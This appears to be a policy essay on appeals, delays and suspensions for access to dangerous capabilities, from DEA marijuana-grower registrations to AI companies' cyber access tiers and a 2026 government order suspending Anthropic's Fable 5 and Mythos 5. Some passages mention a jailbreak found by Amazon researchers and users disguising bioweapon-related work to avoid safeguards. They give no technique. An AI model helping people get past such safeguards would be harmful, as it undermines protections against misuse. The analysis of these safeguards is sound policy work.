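The departures came during a constitutional dispute over judges who work inside agencies. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission couldn't use its own judges to fine people for fraud, because defendants facing such fines have a right to a jury. That ruling has little effect on DEA hearings, since refusing a registration isn't a fine. *SEC Defeats Post-Jarkesy Challenge To Industry Bans* (Corso, 2026) reports that a federal judge similarly decided in January 2026 that the commission could still use in-house proceedings to ban people from the securities industry.

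The appeals court in *Jarkesy* also held that the commission's judges had too much protection from being fired, which kept them out of the President's control. The Supreme Court didn't address that holding. Cadwalader pointed out in *Fifth Circuit Bombshell on SEC ALJs Raises Questions about DEA ALJs* that the DEA's judges have the same protection.

Other courts have disagreed about whether this matters. In *Rabadi v. USDEA* (2024), the Ninth Circuit rejected a doctor's argument that it invalidated the DEA's revocation of his registration. But in December 2025 a Texas judge stopped a Labor Department case on similar grounds, according to Bloomberg Law's *Labor Department Blocked From Adjudicating Whistleblower Case* (2025).

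In February 2025 the Justice Department told Congress that it considered removal protections for administrative law judges unconstitutional and would no longer defend them (JURIST, *US DOJ finds removal restrictions for administrative law judges unconstitutional*, 2025). That made it harder to challenge a judge's authority because of those protections. A federal court rejected such a challenge from MMJ BioPharma, which wanted a DEA registration and disputed the judge's authority to hear its application (Hull, *Court Rejects Challenge to DEA ALJ Hearing Authority Over Removal Power*, 2025).

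These lawsuits would do little for a refused researcher who wants an impartial hearing. If the challengers win, a court may halt the hearing, which leaves her without a registration, or strike down the judge's job protections, which leaves her before a judge whom the other side's superiors can fire. Supporters of the challenges argue that officials who use government power should answer to an elected President, who can then remove a biased or idle judge. That is a reasonable view of how to run a government, but it fits less well with appeals against the government, where the person who loses needs to believe that the judge could have ruled the other way.

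### What a refused AI applicant can do

OpenAI's rule since August has been that Daybreak verification "does not support retries or appeals". It now has one exception, for applicants whom the website offers another attempt. One applicant in *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success* said the website kept inviting retries while support insisted there weren't any.

OpenAI investigates some individual blocks. If its safeguards stop an approved customer's defensive work, the customer can send support the request ID, the time and a redacted description of the task. OpenAI therefore offers more review of a blocked request than of a decision to refuse someone access. The people whose access it removed by mistake that summer had to reapply under its current rules, with no promise of getting it back.

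Anthropic hasn't published a way to appeal a refusal from its cyber program, but it invites applicants to reapply after seven days. Applicants can't edit or cancel an application after submitting it, so someone who notices a mistake has to wait for the decision and, if refused, another seven days before reapplying. They can download a copy of what they submitted, but not a record of the company's reasons for its decision.

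The big advantage of reapplying is speed. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days, so a refused bug hunter who adds better evidence could have a new answer in nine days. None of the government appeals described here is nearly as fast. For an applicant with a missing document, reapplying is a better remedy than a hearing, and a company would be foolish to replace it with one. But neither company has a second route for people who believe the first decision was wrong based on the evidence they had already submitted.

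### Appeals against social media companies

The EU has built that second route for another kind of private company, online platforms. Its Digital Services Act has applied to them generally since February 2024. Under Article 20, a platform that removes a post or suspends an account must give the user at least six months to complain, free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise the answers, and the platform can't leave them entirely to software. Small companies are generally exempt.

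A user who is still unhappy can take the dispute to an outside body under Article 21. National regulators certify these bodies after checking their independence and expertise. The body normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in a complex case. Users pay little or nothing, and the platform pays the body's fees if the user wins. The decision doesn't bind the platform, and the user can still go to court.

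According to the European Commission, the EU's out-of-court dispute settlement bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025 and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. One of the largest, Appeals Centre Europe in Dublin, reported overturning the platform's decision in more than three-quarters of its early rulings, but that figure includes default rulings made because a platform hadn't sent the disputed content.

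Those percentages suggest that the platforms' own complaint systems leave many mistakes uncorrected. As with the reversal rates in *Mathews*, though, they don't measure how often the original decisions are wrong, because the few users who go to an outside body tend to be those most certain of their case.

The EU's Digital Services Act probably doesn't cover a refused application to an AI access program, because it mainly concerns services that spread users' posts to the public. An AI company could still copy the act's system for settling disputes, with changes. Under the act, users choose which body hears their dispute, so the bodies have a reason to rule in users' favour to attract more cases. That is tolerable when the dispute is over a TikTok video, but a company shouldn't let people seeking access for exploit development pick their own reviewer.

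| | Select agents | DEA | OpenAI, Daybreak | Anthropic, cyber | EU platforms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New decider | Health secretary or a delegate | Judge, then Administrator | No | Not promised | Outside body |
| New evidence | Yes | Yes | If the website allows another try | In a new application | Yes |
| Power to reverse | Yes, except for restricted persons | Yes | No | Only by a new decision | Outside body can only recommend |
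| Deadline for an answer | None | None fixed | None | Target for some tiers | Usually 90 days |
| Written record | Yes | Yes, with a published decision | Support messages | Copy of the application | Yes |
| Route to court | Yes | Yes | Ordinary lawsuit | Ordinary lawsuit | Ordinary lawsuit |

The European bodies' limited powers may suit AI companies. If an outside panel could order Anthropic to give someone access to its strongest cyber tier, the panel would be making a decision about danger for which the company would be held responsible. A company could more comfortably agree to accept a panel's findings of fact, such as whether the virologist works where she says she does, and treat its views on the danger of her project as advice.

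### Too many applicants, and attackers who appeal

A company with many applicants could still hear appeals with a small staff. In the earlier example, a check on 100,000 applicants refused about 2,000 honest people. If half of them appealed and a reviewer spent three hours on each case, the work would take 3,000 hours a year, or less than two full-time jobs. The company could reduce this by having people with missing documents reapply and keeping appeals for disputed findings. Workload is a stronger objection for a small developer, and stronger still for a company that refuses many people by automatic rule, though such a company also has more mistakes to find.

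Attackers could also flood the reviewers with hopeless cases. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to temporarily stop processing complaints from people who frequently make obviously unfounded ones, after first warning them.

A more serious worry is that an appeal gives an attacker another chance. It does, but so does reapplying, which the companies already allow in some form. Suppose the check misses one attacker in ten and treats every application afresh. Someone who applies seven times then gets in with probability

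1 − 0.9⁷ ≈ 52%

and under a seven-day rule with quick decisions could finish in about two months. If the company instead allowed one application and one appeal, and the reviewer also missed one attacker in ten, the chance would be 1 − 0.9² = 19%. The real difference is smaller, because a company remembers earlier applications and a forged passport that failed once will usually fail again. An attacker with fresh identities can avoid both problems. Still, a single appeal before someone who sees the whole history is a poor way to probe a system compared with repeated applications.

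The reviewer can be fooled too, and an attacker may have more success with a sympathetic human than with software. A company can lower that risk by keeping the refusal in force until the appeal ends and by having the reviewer confirm new evidence through a contact the applicant didn't supply. If the virologist sends a letter from her head of department, the reviewer should call the department at the number on the university's website, because an impostor who can forge the letter can also put a false telephone number on it.

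## Delay that works as a refusal

A phone call to a university takes a few minutes, but if the reviewer never makes it, the virologist goes without access just as if the company had refused her, and she has no decision to appeal. A delay long enough to have this effect is called a constructive denial.

A delay works as a refusal when it outlasts the applicant's use for the permission, for instance because her grant runs out, and nobody has a deadline for answering her. A slow review is not by itself a refusal, since a reviewer who is waiting for the university to reply is still working on the file.

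An official who is unsure about the virologist can approve her, refuse her or do nothing:

| Choice | What the official must do | If the choice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | Sign the approval | A disaster has the official's name on it |
| Refuse | Give reasons, and perhaps defend them to a judge | A reviewer may reverse the refusal |
| Wait | Nothing | The applicant complains or gives up |

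Even when an official thinks an applicant is probably honest, waiting is the official's safest choice. Delay can also happen without anyone intending it, because officials easily put off difficult files while they handle simpler ones. Waiting is sometimes right, for example when a referee is about to reply or an investigation is about to end. An applicant can't tell whether an official is being careful or is afraid to decide unless she knows what the official is waiting for.

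### Lyle Craker's twelve years

For about half a century, American scientists could lawfully get marijuana from only one farm, which the University of Mississippi ran under a federal contract. In 2001 Lyle Craker, a plant scientist at the University of Massachusetts, asked the DEA to register him as a second grower. A nonprofit that wanted to turn marijuana into a prescription medicine would pay his costs. *Craker v. Drug Enforcement Administration* (Judge Howard, 2013) recounts what followed.

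| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2001 | Craker applies |
| August 2002 | He sends further information at the DEA's request |
| December 2004 | The DEA issues an order to show cause, proposing to refuse him |
| August and December 2005 | An administrative law judge hears the case over nine days |
| February 2007 | The judge recommends approval in an 87-page opinion |
| January 2009 | The DEA's Deputy Administrator refuses him |
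| August 2011 | The DEA declines to reconsider |
| April 2013 | A federal appeals court upholds the refusal |

Craker may have deserved to lose. The judge had thought the marijuana supply inadequate because the National Institute on Drug Abuse, which controlled it, turned away some researchers who already had DEA registrations and health department approval. The Deputy Administrator replied that the institute had turned them away for lack of scientific merit. The institute had more than 1,000 kilograms in stock, over ninety times what Craker proposed to supply. She also concluded that his plan would break the Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs, a 1961 treaty under which a government agency must control the wholesale trade. The court upheld the refusal based only on supply and competition.

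Even a sound refusal shouldn't take as long as Craker's did. The DEA took 28 months after receiving his further information to say that it objected. The Deputy Administrator then took 23 months to act on the judge's recommendation, and the request to reconsider took another 31. Craker had only 30 days to go to court after a final decision, so he filed early in case the 2009 refusal counted as final. The government later argued that he had filed too early for the court to hear his case, but the court disagreed.

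Only the years before December 2004 look like a constructive denial. After that, the DEA gave Craker its reasons, a hearing, and eventually a decision that a court could review.

### The applications nobody decided

In August 2016 the DEA announced that it wanted more marijuana growers, who could operate independently if they got its written approval before distributing any. Craker applied again. So did the Scottsdale Research Institute, Sue Sisley's company in Arizona. Sisley was a doctor testing marijuana as a treatment for veterans with post-traumatic stress disorder. Her lawyers, Zorn and Pennington, wrote in *Amended Petition for a Writ of Mandamus* (2019) that the Mississippi marijuana had arrived as a powder containing sticks and seeds, and that some of it was mouldy.

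By the summer of 2019 the DEA had neither approved nor refused any of the new growers, though it was still handling other manufacturers' applications. According to Zorn and Pennington, the DEA said in a 2016 presentation that the process normally took four to six months, and when Siemens applied in December 2018 to make a Schedule II substance, the agency published the required notice about three months later.

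The growers didn't know that the Justice Department doubted the whole policy. Reason's *A Formerly Secret Memo Explains the DEA's Long Delay* recounts that Attorney General Jeff Sessions hinted at the problem in April 2018, when he told Congress that a treaty required changes. That June, the department's Office of Legal Counsel advised the DEA, in an opinion the department kept secret, that the 2016 policy violated the Single Convention. The summary in the Justice Department's *Licensing Marijuana Cultivation in Compliance with the Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs* explains that the DEA or its agent must own and hold each crop, and must take control of its distribution within four months of harvest.

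In a letter to Congress, the Scottsdale Research Institute (2020) argued that the DEA had left the applications undecided because refusing them would have meant giving reasons that the public and the courts could examine. The record doesn't prove this motive. Officials may have believed that they couldn't lawfully approve anyone until they had written new rules. If so, they could have told the growers in one paragraph, and the growers could have planned around it. Members of Congress had asked about the applications in ten letters over two years.

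In June 2019 the institute asked a federal appeals court for a writ of mandamus, an order requiring an official to perform a duty. Courts grant the writ for delay only in extreme cases. They consider any timetable Congress has set, whether the delay affects people's health, whose interests it harms and what other work the agency would have to put aside. The applicant doesn't have to prove bad faith.

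The court told the DEA to respond. Two days before the response was due, the agency announced that it was moving the applications forward but wanted to write new rules before deciding any of them. The DEA counted 33 pending applications, according to lawyers writing on JD Supra. In its announcement, the DEA (2019) also said that the number of people registered to study marijuana and its derivatives had risen from 384 to 542 in two years. The agency was evidently willing to approve people to study marijuana while approving nobody new to grow it.

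The institute had asked the court only to make the DEA publish a notice of its application, which the law required within 90 days. After the DEA published a corrected notice in October, the D.C. Circuit denied the petition as moot in *In re Scottsdale Research Institute* (2019). The court also declined to supervise the remaining deadlines, because the institute hadn't shown a "history of chronic delay", but it allowed the institute to return if there was significant delay later. After three years, Sisley still had no decision on the application.

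The institute sued again in March 2020, this time under the Freedom of Information Act, to get the legal opinion. The Justice Department settled and published the opinion on 29 April, 23 days before public comments were due on the DEA's proposed rules. The DEA adopted the rules in December. The following May, the DEA (2021) announced that it had sent several growers agreements to sign as the next step towards approval. It approved the institute that autumn, five years after Sisley applied.

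Craker's second application was still pending in August 2022, when the appeals court rejected his and the institute's challenge to the new rules. He had objected that the DEA was applying 2020 rules to his 2016 application, but Judge Kayatta (2022), in *Craker v. United States Drug Enforcement Administration*, wrote that filing an application doesn't entitle the applicant to be judged under the rules in force that day. A delay can therefore lead to a refusal, because an applicant who met the conditions when she applied may no longer meet them when the agency reviews her application.

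Another would-be grower applied in July 2014, and the DEA refused him in May 2023, after a judge had recommended it.

### The inspector general's figures

The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *The Drug Enforcement Administration's Adjudication of Registrant Actions* (2014) shows that people other than marijuana growers also waited. It examined all 178 contested cases that the DEA decided from 2008 through 2012, including both refusals and attempts to take away existing registrations. The average case took 730 days in 2009 and 366 days in 2012.

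No law set a time limit. After a court found that the DEA had violated a pharmacy's right to a timely hearing, the agency gave itself a goal of 180 days for cases in which it had suspended somebody immediately. But suspension cases that went to a judge took an average of 647 days in 2008 and 459 in 2012.

The delay in those cases came mainly from the office of the agency's head. When the suspended person asked for no postponements, the judges finished in 105 days on average, well within the 150 days allowed. The head of the agency was supposed to decide within 30 days of receiving the judge's recommendation, but her office took an average of 203. It took just as long in 13 suspension cases where the DEA's own precedents left only one possible answer, such as when a doctor had lost a state licence, so the difficulty of the decision can't explain that delay.

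Some of the delay came from the people whose registrations were at stake. In one case that lasted more than four years, the judge granted such a person 19 extensions. But applicants usually have the most to lose from delay. One suspended her job search because most of the posts she wanted required a DEA registration, and she couldn't tell employers when she would have one. The DEA approved her nine months after her hearing.

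An average like 366 days is also less informative than it looks, because it covers only finished cases. The growers' applications wouldn't have counted toward it while they were undecided. An agency can improve its average by deciding the easy cases and ignoring the rest. A company that reports how fast it decides should also report how many applications are pending and how old the oldest one is.

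### What Congress tried

In 2015, before Sisley applied, Congress passed a law giving the DEA 90 days to publish a notice of an application to make a Schedule I drug for clinical trials. The agency then had another 90 days after the public comment period to register the applicant or issue an order to show cause. Missing a deadline had no automatic consequence, so an applicant had to sue to enforce it.

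The DEA also sets quotas for how much of certain drugs each manufacturer may produce. According to GAO's *Controlled Substances* (2015), it missed its own time limits for quota applications in every year from 2001 through 2014.

The 2022 marijuana research law is stricter. Once a researcher's application is complete, the DEA has 60 days to approve it or ask for more information. After the researcher supplies the information, the agency has 30 days to approve or refuse, and it must explain a refusal in writing. Similar limits apply to growers when the DEA has announced that it wants more growers. The agency can still delay the start of the 60 days by finding something missing from the application.

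The HALT Fentanyl Act of 2025 lets some researchers start work without waiting for the DEA's approval. If the National Institutes of Health fund the virologist's LSD experiment and she is already registered to do research with a Schedule II drug, she can send the DEA a notice describing the work and begin 30 days later, even if the DEA has not replied. If she has no research registration, she must wait for the DEA, which has 45 days to register her or issue an order to show cause.

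An order to show cause still leads into a contested case with no deadline. In DEA's *MCRGC, LLC; Decision and Order* (2025), the agency refused a New Orleans company's application more than 17 months after issuing the order. Such decisions also can't show whether the DEA is meeting its 60-day limit for marijuana researchers, because the DEA writes them only when it opposes an application. To judge either law, researchers would need the DEA to publish how long successful applicants waited.

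The government can also shorten a queue by giving some applicants an easier route. DEA's *Schedules of Controlled Substances* (2026), a rule that took effect in April, moved marijuana covered by state medical licences into Schedule III and created an expedited federal registration for the licence holders. Forty states have such licensing systems.

### Two days, two weeks and no target

Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications in two days and Red Team Access applications in two weeks, but it has no target for Specialized Access, its highest cyber tier. The two targets are far shorter than anything the DEA achieved, though Anthropic's staff mostly check documents and don't hold hearings.

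However, a target isn't a deadline. Anthropic warns that Red Team reviews are taking longer than two weeks because of high demand, but its program page doesn't give the average. Anthropic tells applicants whose reviews take longer that they don't need to reapply or contact support. This is sensible if the queue is moving, but a firm whose application has been lost will keep waiting if it follows the same advice.

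Anthropic handles the wait better than the DEA did, because a firm that qualifies for a lower tier can use that tier in the meantime. The DEA probably could not have given Craker a partial registration.

Applications for the highest tier can stall for the same reason the growers' did. Anthropic reviews them with the US government, so each can be waiting for the other, and the applicant can't see which one has the file. The DEA wanted to approve growers in 2016, but another part of the Justice Department held this up for years. Anthropic has good reason not to promise a quick answer about who may attack a power grid, even in a test. It could still tell each applicant when it sent the file to officials and when it next expects to hear from them.

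Delay also does more harm when the tool changes quickly. Marijuana that Sisley couldn't grow in 2017 was still worth studying in 2021, but a hospital's security team wants a new model in its first weeks, before criminals have tools equally good at finding the same flaws.

### When the deadline passes

A deadline needs a default rule, which determines what happens if nobody decides in time.

| If nobody decides in time | What the applicant gets | Main drawback |
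|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens | More waiting | Reviewers can miss the deadline at no cost |
| Automatic approval | Access | Attackers get in unchecked |
| Automatic refusal | A decision she can appeal | Reviewers can refuse people by ignoring them |
| A senior reviewer takes over | A named person who must decide | The senior reviewer may become the next queue |
| Temporary access to a lower tier | Part of what she needs | No help if her work needs the higher tier |

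Automatic approval is less reckless than it sounds. A company that wants to test a new drug on people may generally begin 30 days after the Food and Drug Administration receives its application, unless the agency stops it. The HALT Fentanyl Act sets the same period for researchers who already hold a DEA registration and have federal funding or clearance for their project. Drug trials also need an ethics board's approval, so in both cases somebody has already done part of the checking. A first-time applicant to an AI company may not have passed any check.

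Return to the program with 100,000 applicants, 10 of them malicious, and a check that catches 9. Suppose that 1,000 applications miss the deadline and the company approves them all unchecked. On average they include 0.1 malicious applicants, and the check would have caught 0.09. Suppose also that getting in on time saves each honest applicant $5,000 of work, or about $5 million in total. Automatic approval is then worthwhile only if an admitted attacker does less than

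$5 million ÷ 0.09 ≈ $56 million

of harm on average. That could be true of a tier for defenders, but not of one that helps with a pandemic virus.

The late applications probably aren't a random sample either. Reviewers finish the easy ones first, so the late ones will include more applicants who raised concerns. If late applicants are ten times as likely to be malicious, the threshold falls to about $5.6 million. An attacker could also exploit the rule by submitting thousands of worthless applications, so that reviewers fall behind and the attacker's real application is approved unread.

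Automatic refusal avoids these dangers and still ends the applicant's uncertainty. The Freedom of Information Act has a version of this rule. An agency generally has 20 working days to answer a request for documents, and if it misses the deadline, the requester can go straight to court. If the DEA's silence had counted as a refusal in 2017, Sisley could have asked a judge to review it then, and government lawyers would have had to give reasons for it.

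The same rule gives an AI applicant much less, because no court would review the company's decision. It would help her only if the company heard appeals and gave them to someone with time to read her file. The company should record the reason for refusal as "no decision in time", so that nobody mistakes it for a finding against her. It should also count these refusals separately in its published figures, so that customers and journalists can see how often its reviewers failed to answer.

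## Suspension, revocation and emergency withdrawal of access

Suppose Anthropic approves the virologist, and she spends eight months planning her Nipah experiments with the model, then suddenly loses access. A refused applicant loses something she hoped to have, but the virologist has already hired a postdoc and promised results to a funder because she expected to keep the model. The law treats the two differently because a licence holder usually has the "legitimate claim" that *Roth* requires. The judge in the 2026 pharmacy case distinguished the pharmacy from an applicant for this reason.

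An applicant has no access to misuse while the organisation considers the application, but a user under suspicion can carry on while it decides whether to suspend her. The organisation has better evidence about the user, though, because it can look at what she has done with her access.

US agencies must normally warn a licence holder in writing and allow a chance to correct the problem before revoking the licence. The Administrative Procedure Act makes exceptions for wilful violations and threats to public health or safety. In an emergency, the government may therefore act first, provided that a prompt hearing follows. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted that the government may act before a hearing in a 1908 case about 47 barrels of poultry that Chicago officials considered rotten. The owner could sue afterwards if the poultry was sound.

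*Barry v. Barchi* (1979) shows why a prompt hearing after suspension matters. New York suspended John Barchi, a harness racing trainer, for 15 days after a drug test on one of his horses. The Court held that the state could suspend him before a hearing, but that it had violated due process because its law didn't guarantee him a prompt one afterwards, so he could have served the whole suspension before anyone decided whether he deserved it.

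### The DEA's immediate suspension orders

The DEA can suspend a registration at once if there is an "imminent danger to the public health or safety". Under U.S. Code's *21 U.S.C. § 824*, this requires

- a failure by the registered person to prevent diversion or meet another legal obligation
- a substantial likelihood of an immediate threat of death, serious injury or drug abuse if the DEA doesn't suspend the registration

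A researcher with a messy logbook shouldn't meet this test, but one whose technician is selling the laboratory's LSD probably would. Congress added the definition in 2016, which raised the threshold, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of West Virginia (2019). In an ordinary case, the DEA must also consider the person's plan for correcting the problem before it takes the registration away. The 2016 act exempted immediate suspensions from that requirement.

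Officials may also use emergency suspension too little. At a hearing in the U.S. House of Representatives (2018), a member said that the DEA's immediate suspensions had fallen from 65 in 2011 to six in 2017, and asked whether the agency was protecting the public from the opioid trade. The decline began years before the 2016 act, so the act's stricter definition can't fully explain it.

A suspension lasts until the DEA's case and any court review are over, unless the DEA withdraws it or a court dissolves it. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General found that in every year from 2008 to 2012, the DEA missed its own 180-day goal for deciding these cases.

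A simple calculation shows why it can be right to suspend first and still wrong to take so long. Suppose a company's monitoring flags 50 users, one of whom is an attacker. Each of the other 49 loses $55 of work per day without access, which is about $20,000 a year. Suspending all 50 then costs the honest users

49 × $55 ≈ $2,700 per day

and is worthwhile if the attacker would otherwise do more harm than that each day. Many attackers would. But a review that clears the honest users after 10 days limits their loss to about $27,000. If it takes 459 days, the DEA's average in 2012 for suspension cases that went to a judge, they lose about $1.2 million, and the extra 449 days don't stop any more attackers.

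### Suspending a laboratory

The CDC and the USDA can suspend a laboratory's select agent registration if it breaks the rules or if they consider it necessary to protect public health and safety. A suspended laboratory must immediately stop work with the agents, secure them and follow instructions about what to do with them. It can appeal in writing within 30 days.

In July 2019 the CDC stopped select agent work at the Army's infectious disease institute at Fort Detrick, partly because of problems with its system for decontaminating wastewater. The CDC let the institute resume some of the work in November and the rest in the spring of 2020, so not every project had to wait for the last repair. However, a suspended laboratory usually still has the pathogens in its freezers, so the CDC has to trust the same staff whose work it has just criticized.

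### 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June, along with Mythos 5, the less restricted version for chosen partners. The government had helped test Fable beforehand. A person close to Anthropic said that officials had approved the release, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

That week, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a jailbreak for Fable and told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on 11 June, during a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The next day, officials told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models, and gave it 90 minutes.

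At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model and threatening criminal and civil penalties. The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including a Canadian postdoc on a visa in Boston and Anthropic's own foreign staff, because US law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner as exporting it to their home country. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so by 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone.

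In the letter, Lutnick cited the general risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would use the models, but he gave no supporting facts. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objects that officials had supplied only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The company responded to a report that it believed was the basis for the order, much as Joseph Poett had to guess which organisation the FBI objected to. Customers got less warning than Anthropic did and had nobody in government to ask.

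### An "is informed" letter

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The department often uses such letters to stop sales of chip-making equipment to specific Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls the breadth of Lutnick's letter unprecedented.

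He cited two powers, neither of which obviously supports a ban on Canadians. Under a rule published by the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the department's export controls, the department can require a licence when there is an "unacceptable risk" that a product will serve military intelligence in listed countries. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

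Lawyers also disputed whether using a model over the internet counts as an export, because the user receives answers while the model stays on Anthropic's computers. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the bureau treated remote use of software as outside its rules. In January 2026 the House of Representatives had passed a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests many members thought it lacked that power.

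The department could reply that foreign companies can copy a model's abilities by collecting its answers, so access gives away some of the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this analogy weak. Programmers can, with difficulty, recover source code from finished software, yet the rules don't treat giving that software to a foreigner in the United States as an export. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thought the legal framework at least plausible, particularly for answers that help someone build a cyberweapon. On that view, the case for banning all use depends on whether Anthropic's filters could block those answers, which was the fact in dispute.

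### The remedies on paper

Anthropic could apply for a licence, but the bureau reviews applications under the military intelligence rule with a presumption of denial.

It could also appeal. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Appeals and Judicial Review*, anyone directly harmed by an export decision may appeal within 45 days to the Under Secretary who heads the bureau. The Under Secretary may refuse a hearing, but must decide in a "reasonable time" and give written reasons. The original decision stays in force during the appeal unless the Under Secretary suspends it. This procedure is tolerable when a junior licensing officer has made a mistake, but it is less suitable here because Lutnick signed the letter himself and the Under Secretary works for him.

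Export control decisions are harder than usual to challenge in court because Congress exempted them from the Administrative Procedure Act's main sections on hearings and judicial review (U.S. Code). The exemption also covers the section that normally requires an agency to warn a licence holder before acting. A company can still argue that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution.

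A customer, Legion LegalTech, was the first to go to court. The US company, which has employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and asked a federal judge to cancel the order, The Next Web (2026) reported. The department withdrew the order a week later, which made the request largely moot.

### The dispute over the danger

The government argued that it had no better option. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner had demonstrated a serious jailbreak and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes a White House official who called the order a "last resort" and said that the government had first spent hours pleading with Anthropic to cooperate. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*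 (2026), officials accuse the company of brushing off their concerns, while a source close to Anthropic says that it never refused to fix anything and hadn't received any details. The two sides also disagree about whether Amodei was at a wellness retreat that day. A written notice and a written reply would have settled much of this dispute.

Officials had other reasons to distrust Anthropic. They had approved 111 organisations to use an earlier Mythos model, and the company later told them it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. Anthropic cut off the firm's access when they asked. Herrera and Nolan, citing the *Washington Post*, write that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. If so, the jailbreak may only have prompted an order that some officials already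 wanted, and Anthropic couldn't get the order lifted just by fixing the jailbreak.

Critics suspected that the June order was really meant to punish Anthropic for its views. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had blacklisted the company because it wouldn't drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order. Using export controls that way would raise the First Amendment problem in *Vullo*. But OpenAI was also under pressure in June, from government reviews it described as unsustainable.

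Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief, organised an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. It had over 40 signatures by the Sunday evening (Axios, *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*) and nearly 150 by Tuesday (Axios, *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026). The signatories included security researchers and senior staff at companies such as Adobe, Zoom and Sophos. They argued that other models, including Chinese ones, could already do what Amazon had shown, so the order took a good tool from defenders and did little to stop attackers. Stamos explained that Fable could write a "proof of concept", a short piece of code that shows a flaw is real. Attackers can build on such code, but defenders need it to decide what to repair first.

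Whether the order was worthwhile depends largely on whether the signatories were right about other models. If 100 million people used the two models and each lost ten cents of work per day, the order cost $10 million a day, or $180 million over its 18 days. To be worthwhile, it had to prevent more than that in harm that attackers could not have done with another model. If weaker models could do the same things, it prevented almost no such harm.

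Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports later tests in which several weaker models found the same flaws as Fable, and every model tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the one exploit demonstration. Anthropic had a stake in the result, but anyone with access to the report and those models could repeat the test. Officials couldn't have known the result on the Friday evening, when they had a warning from a credible company and a developer who told them not to worry. A short suspension was defensible on that evidence. By the following Tuesday, after days of meetings with Anthropic's engineers, they had enough information to review the suspension.

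### How the order ended

On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress wrote to Lutnick. In the letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026), they asked what evidence he had, whether Anthropic had seen it and had a chance to fix the problem, what it would take to lift the order, and who would decide. They wanted answers by 26 June.

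That day, Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees. The list included more than 100 US companies and agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", as quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), so an approved hospital could lose Mythos again without having done anything wrong. Fable, the version with stronger safeguards, stayed off for everyone and came back last.

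On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the order, and access returned the next day. He attributed the decision to a new evaluation of the risk that the models would reach the wrong hands. By then Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, and had promised the government earlier access to new models and quicker warnings about jailbreaks. The new classifier also blocked ordinary programmers' harmless coding requests more often.

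Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) noted that it wasn't clear which of these changes had persuaded officials. Other developers therefore can't tell from the case how to avoid a similar order.

### OpenAI's August removals

When OpenAI removed individual researchers from the Blue tier in August and told them to reapply, it said it had "corrected a technical issue in our verification process" and apologised for its error.

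The wording leaves it unclear which step was the mistake. If a software fault removed people who had properly passed, OpenAI should have restored their access. If the fault had earlier let in people who hadn't passed, it made sense to check them again. In both cases OpenAI made the error and the researchers suffered the consequences, including any who failed the second check for reasons that support staff couldn't disclose.

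Nobody was accusing these researchers of misuse, and Blue is the lower tier, so OpenAI could have given them two weeks to reverify before removing anyone. At about the same time, it gave individual users until 1 September to set up a physical security key. A deadline like that protects a researcher in the middle of a project, and OpenAI could still have cut off anyone whose activity looked dangerous.

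### Anthropic's September cut-offs

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that it had cut off several users that year because their activity resembled research on biological weapons. The evidence, as described in Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*, which draws on the *New York Times*, was a combination of things:

- One researcher reached Claude from a country where Anthropic doesn't offer it, through US-based servers and an automatically generated account.
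- Requests came through a platform that served many life scientists, including virologists with ties to military institutions.
- Users disguised the purpose of their work to avoid the safeguards.
- One scientist wanted help with a grant proposal to modify the chikungunya virus, which mosquitoes spread, and study its transmissibility and its ability to evade immunity.

Anthropic said that it didn't know whether the researchers meant any harm. Scientists who design vaccines also study how viruses evade immunity.

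The first item alone justifies closing an account, whatever the project was. Anthropic can prove it from its own records without calling anybody a weapons researcher. A warning would also have been unwise, since people who hide their location can move to a new account in minutes.

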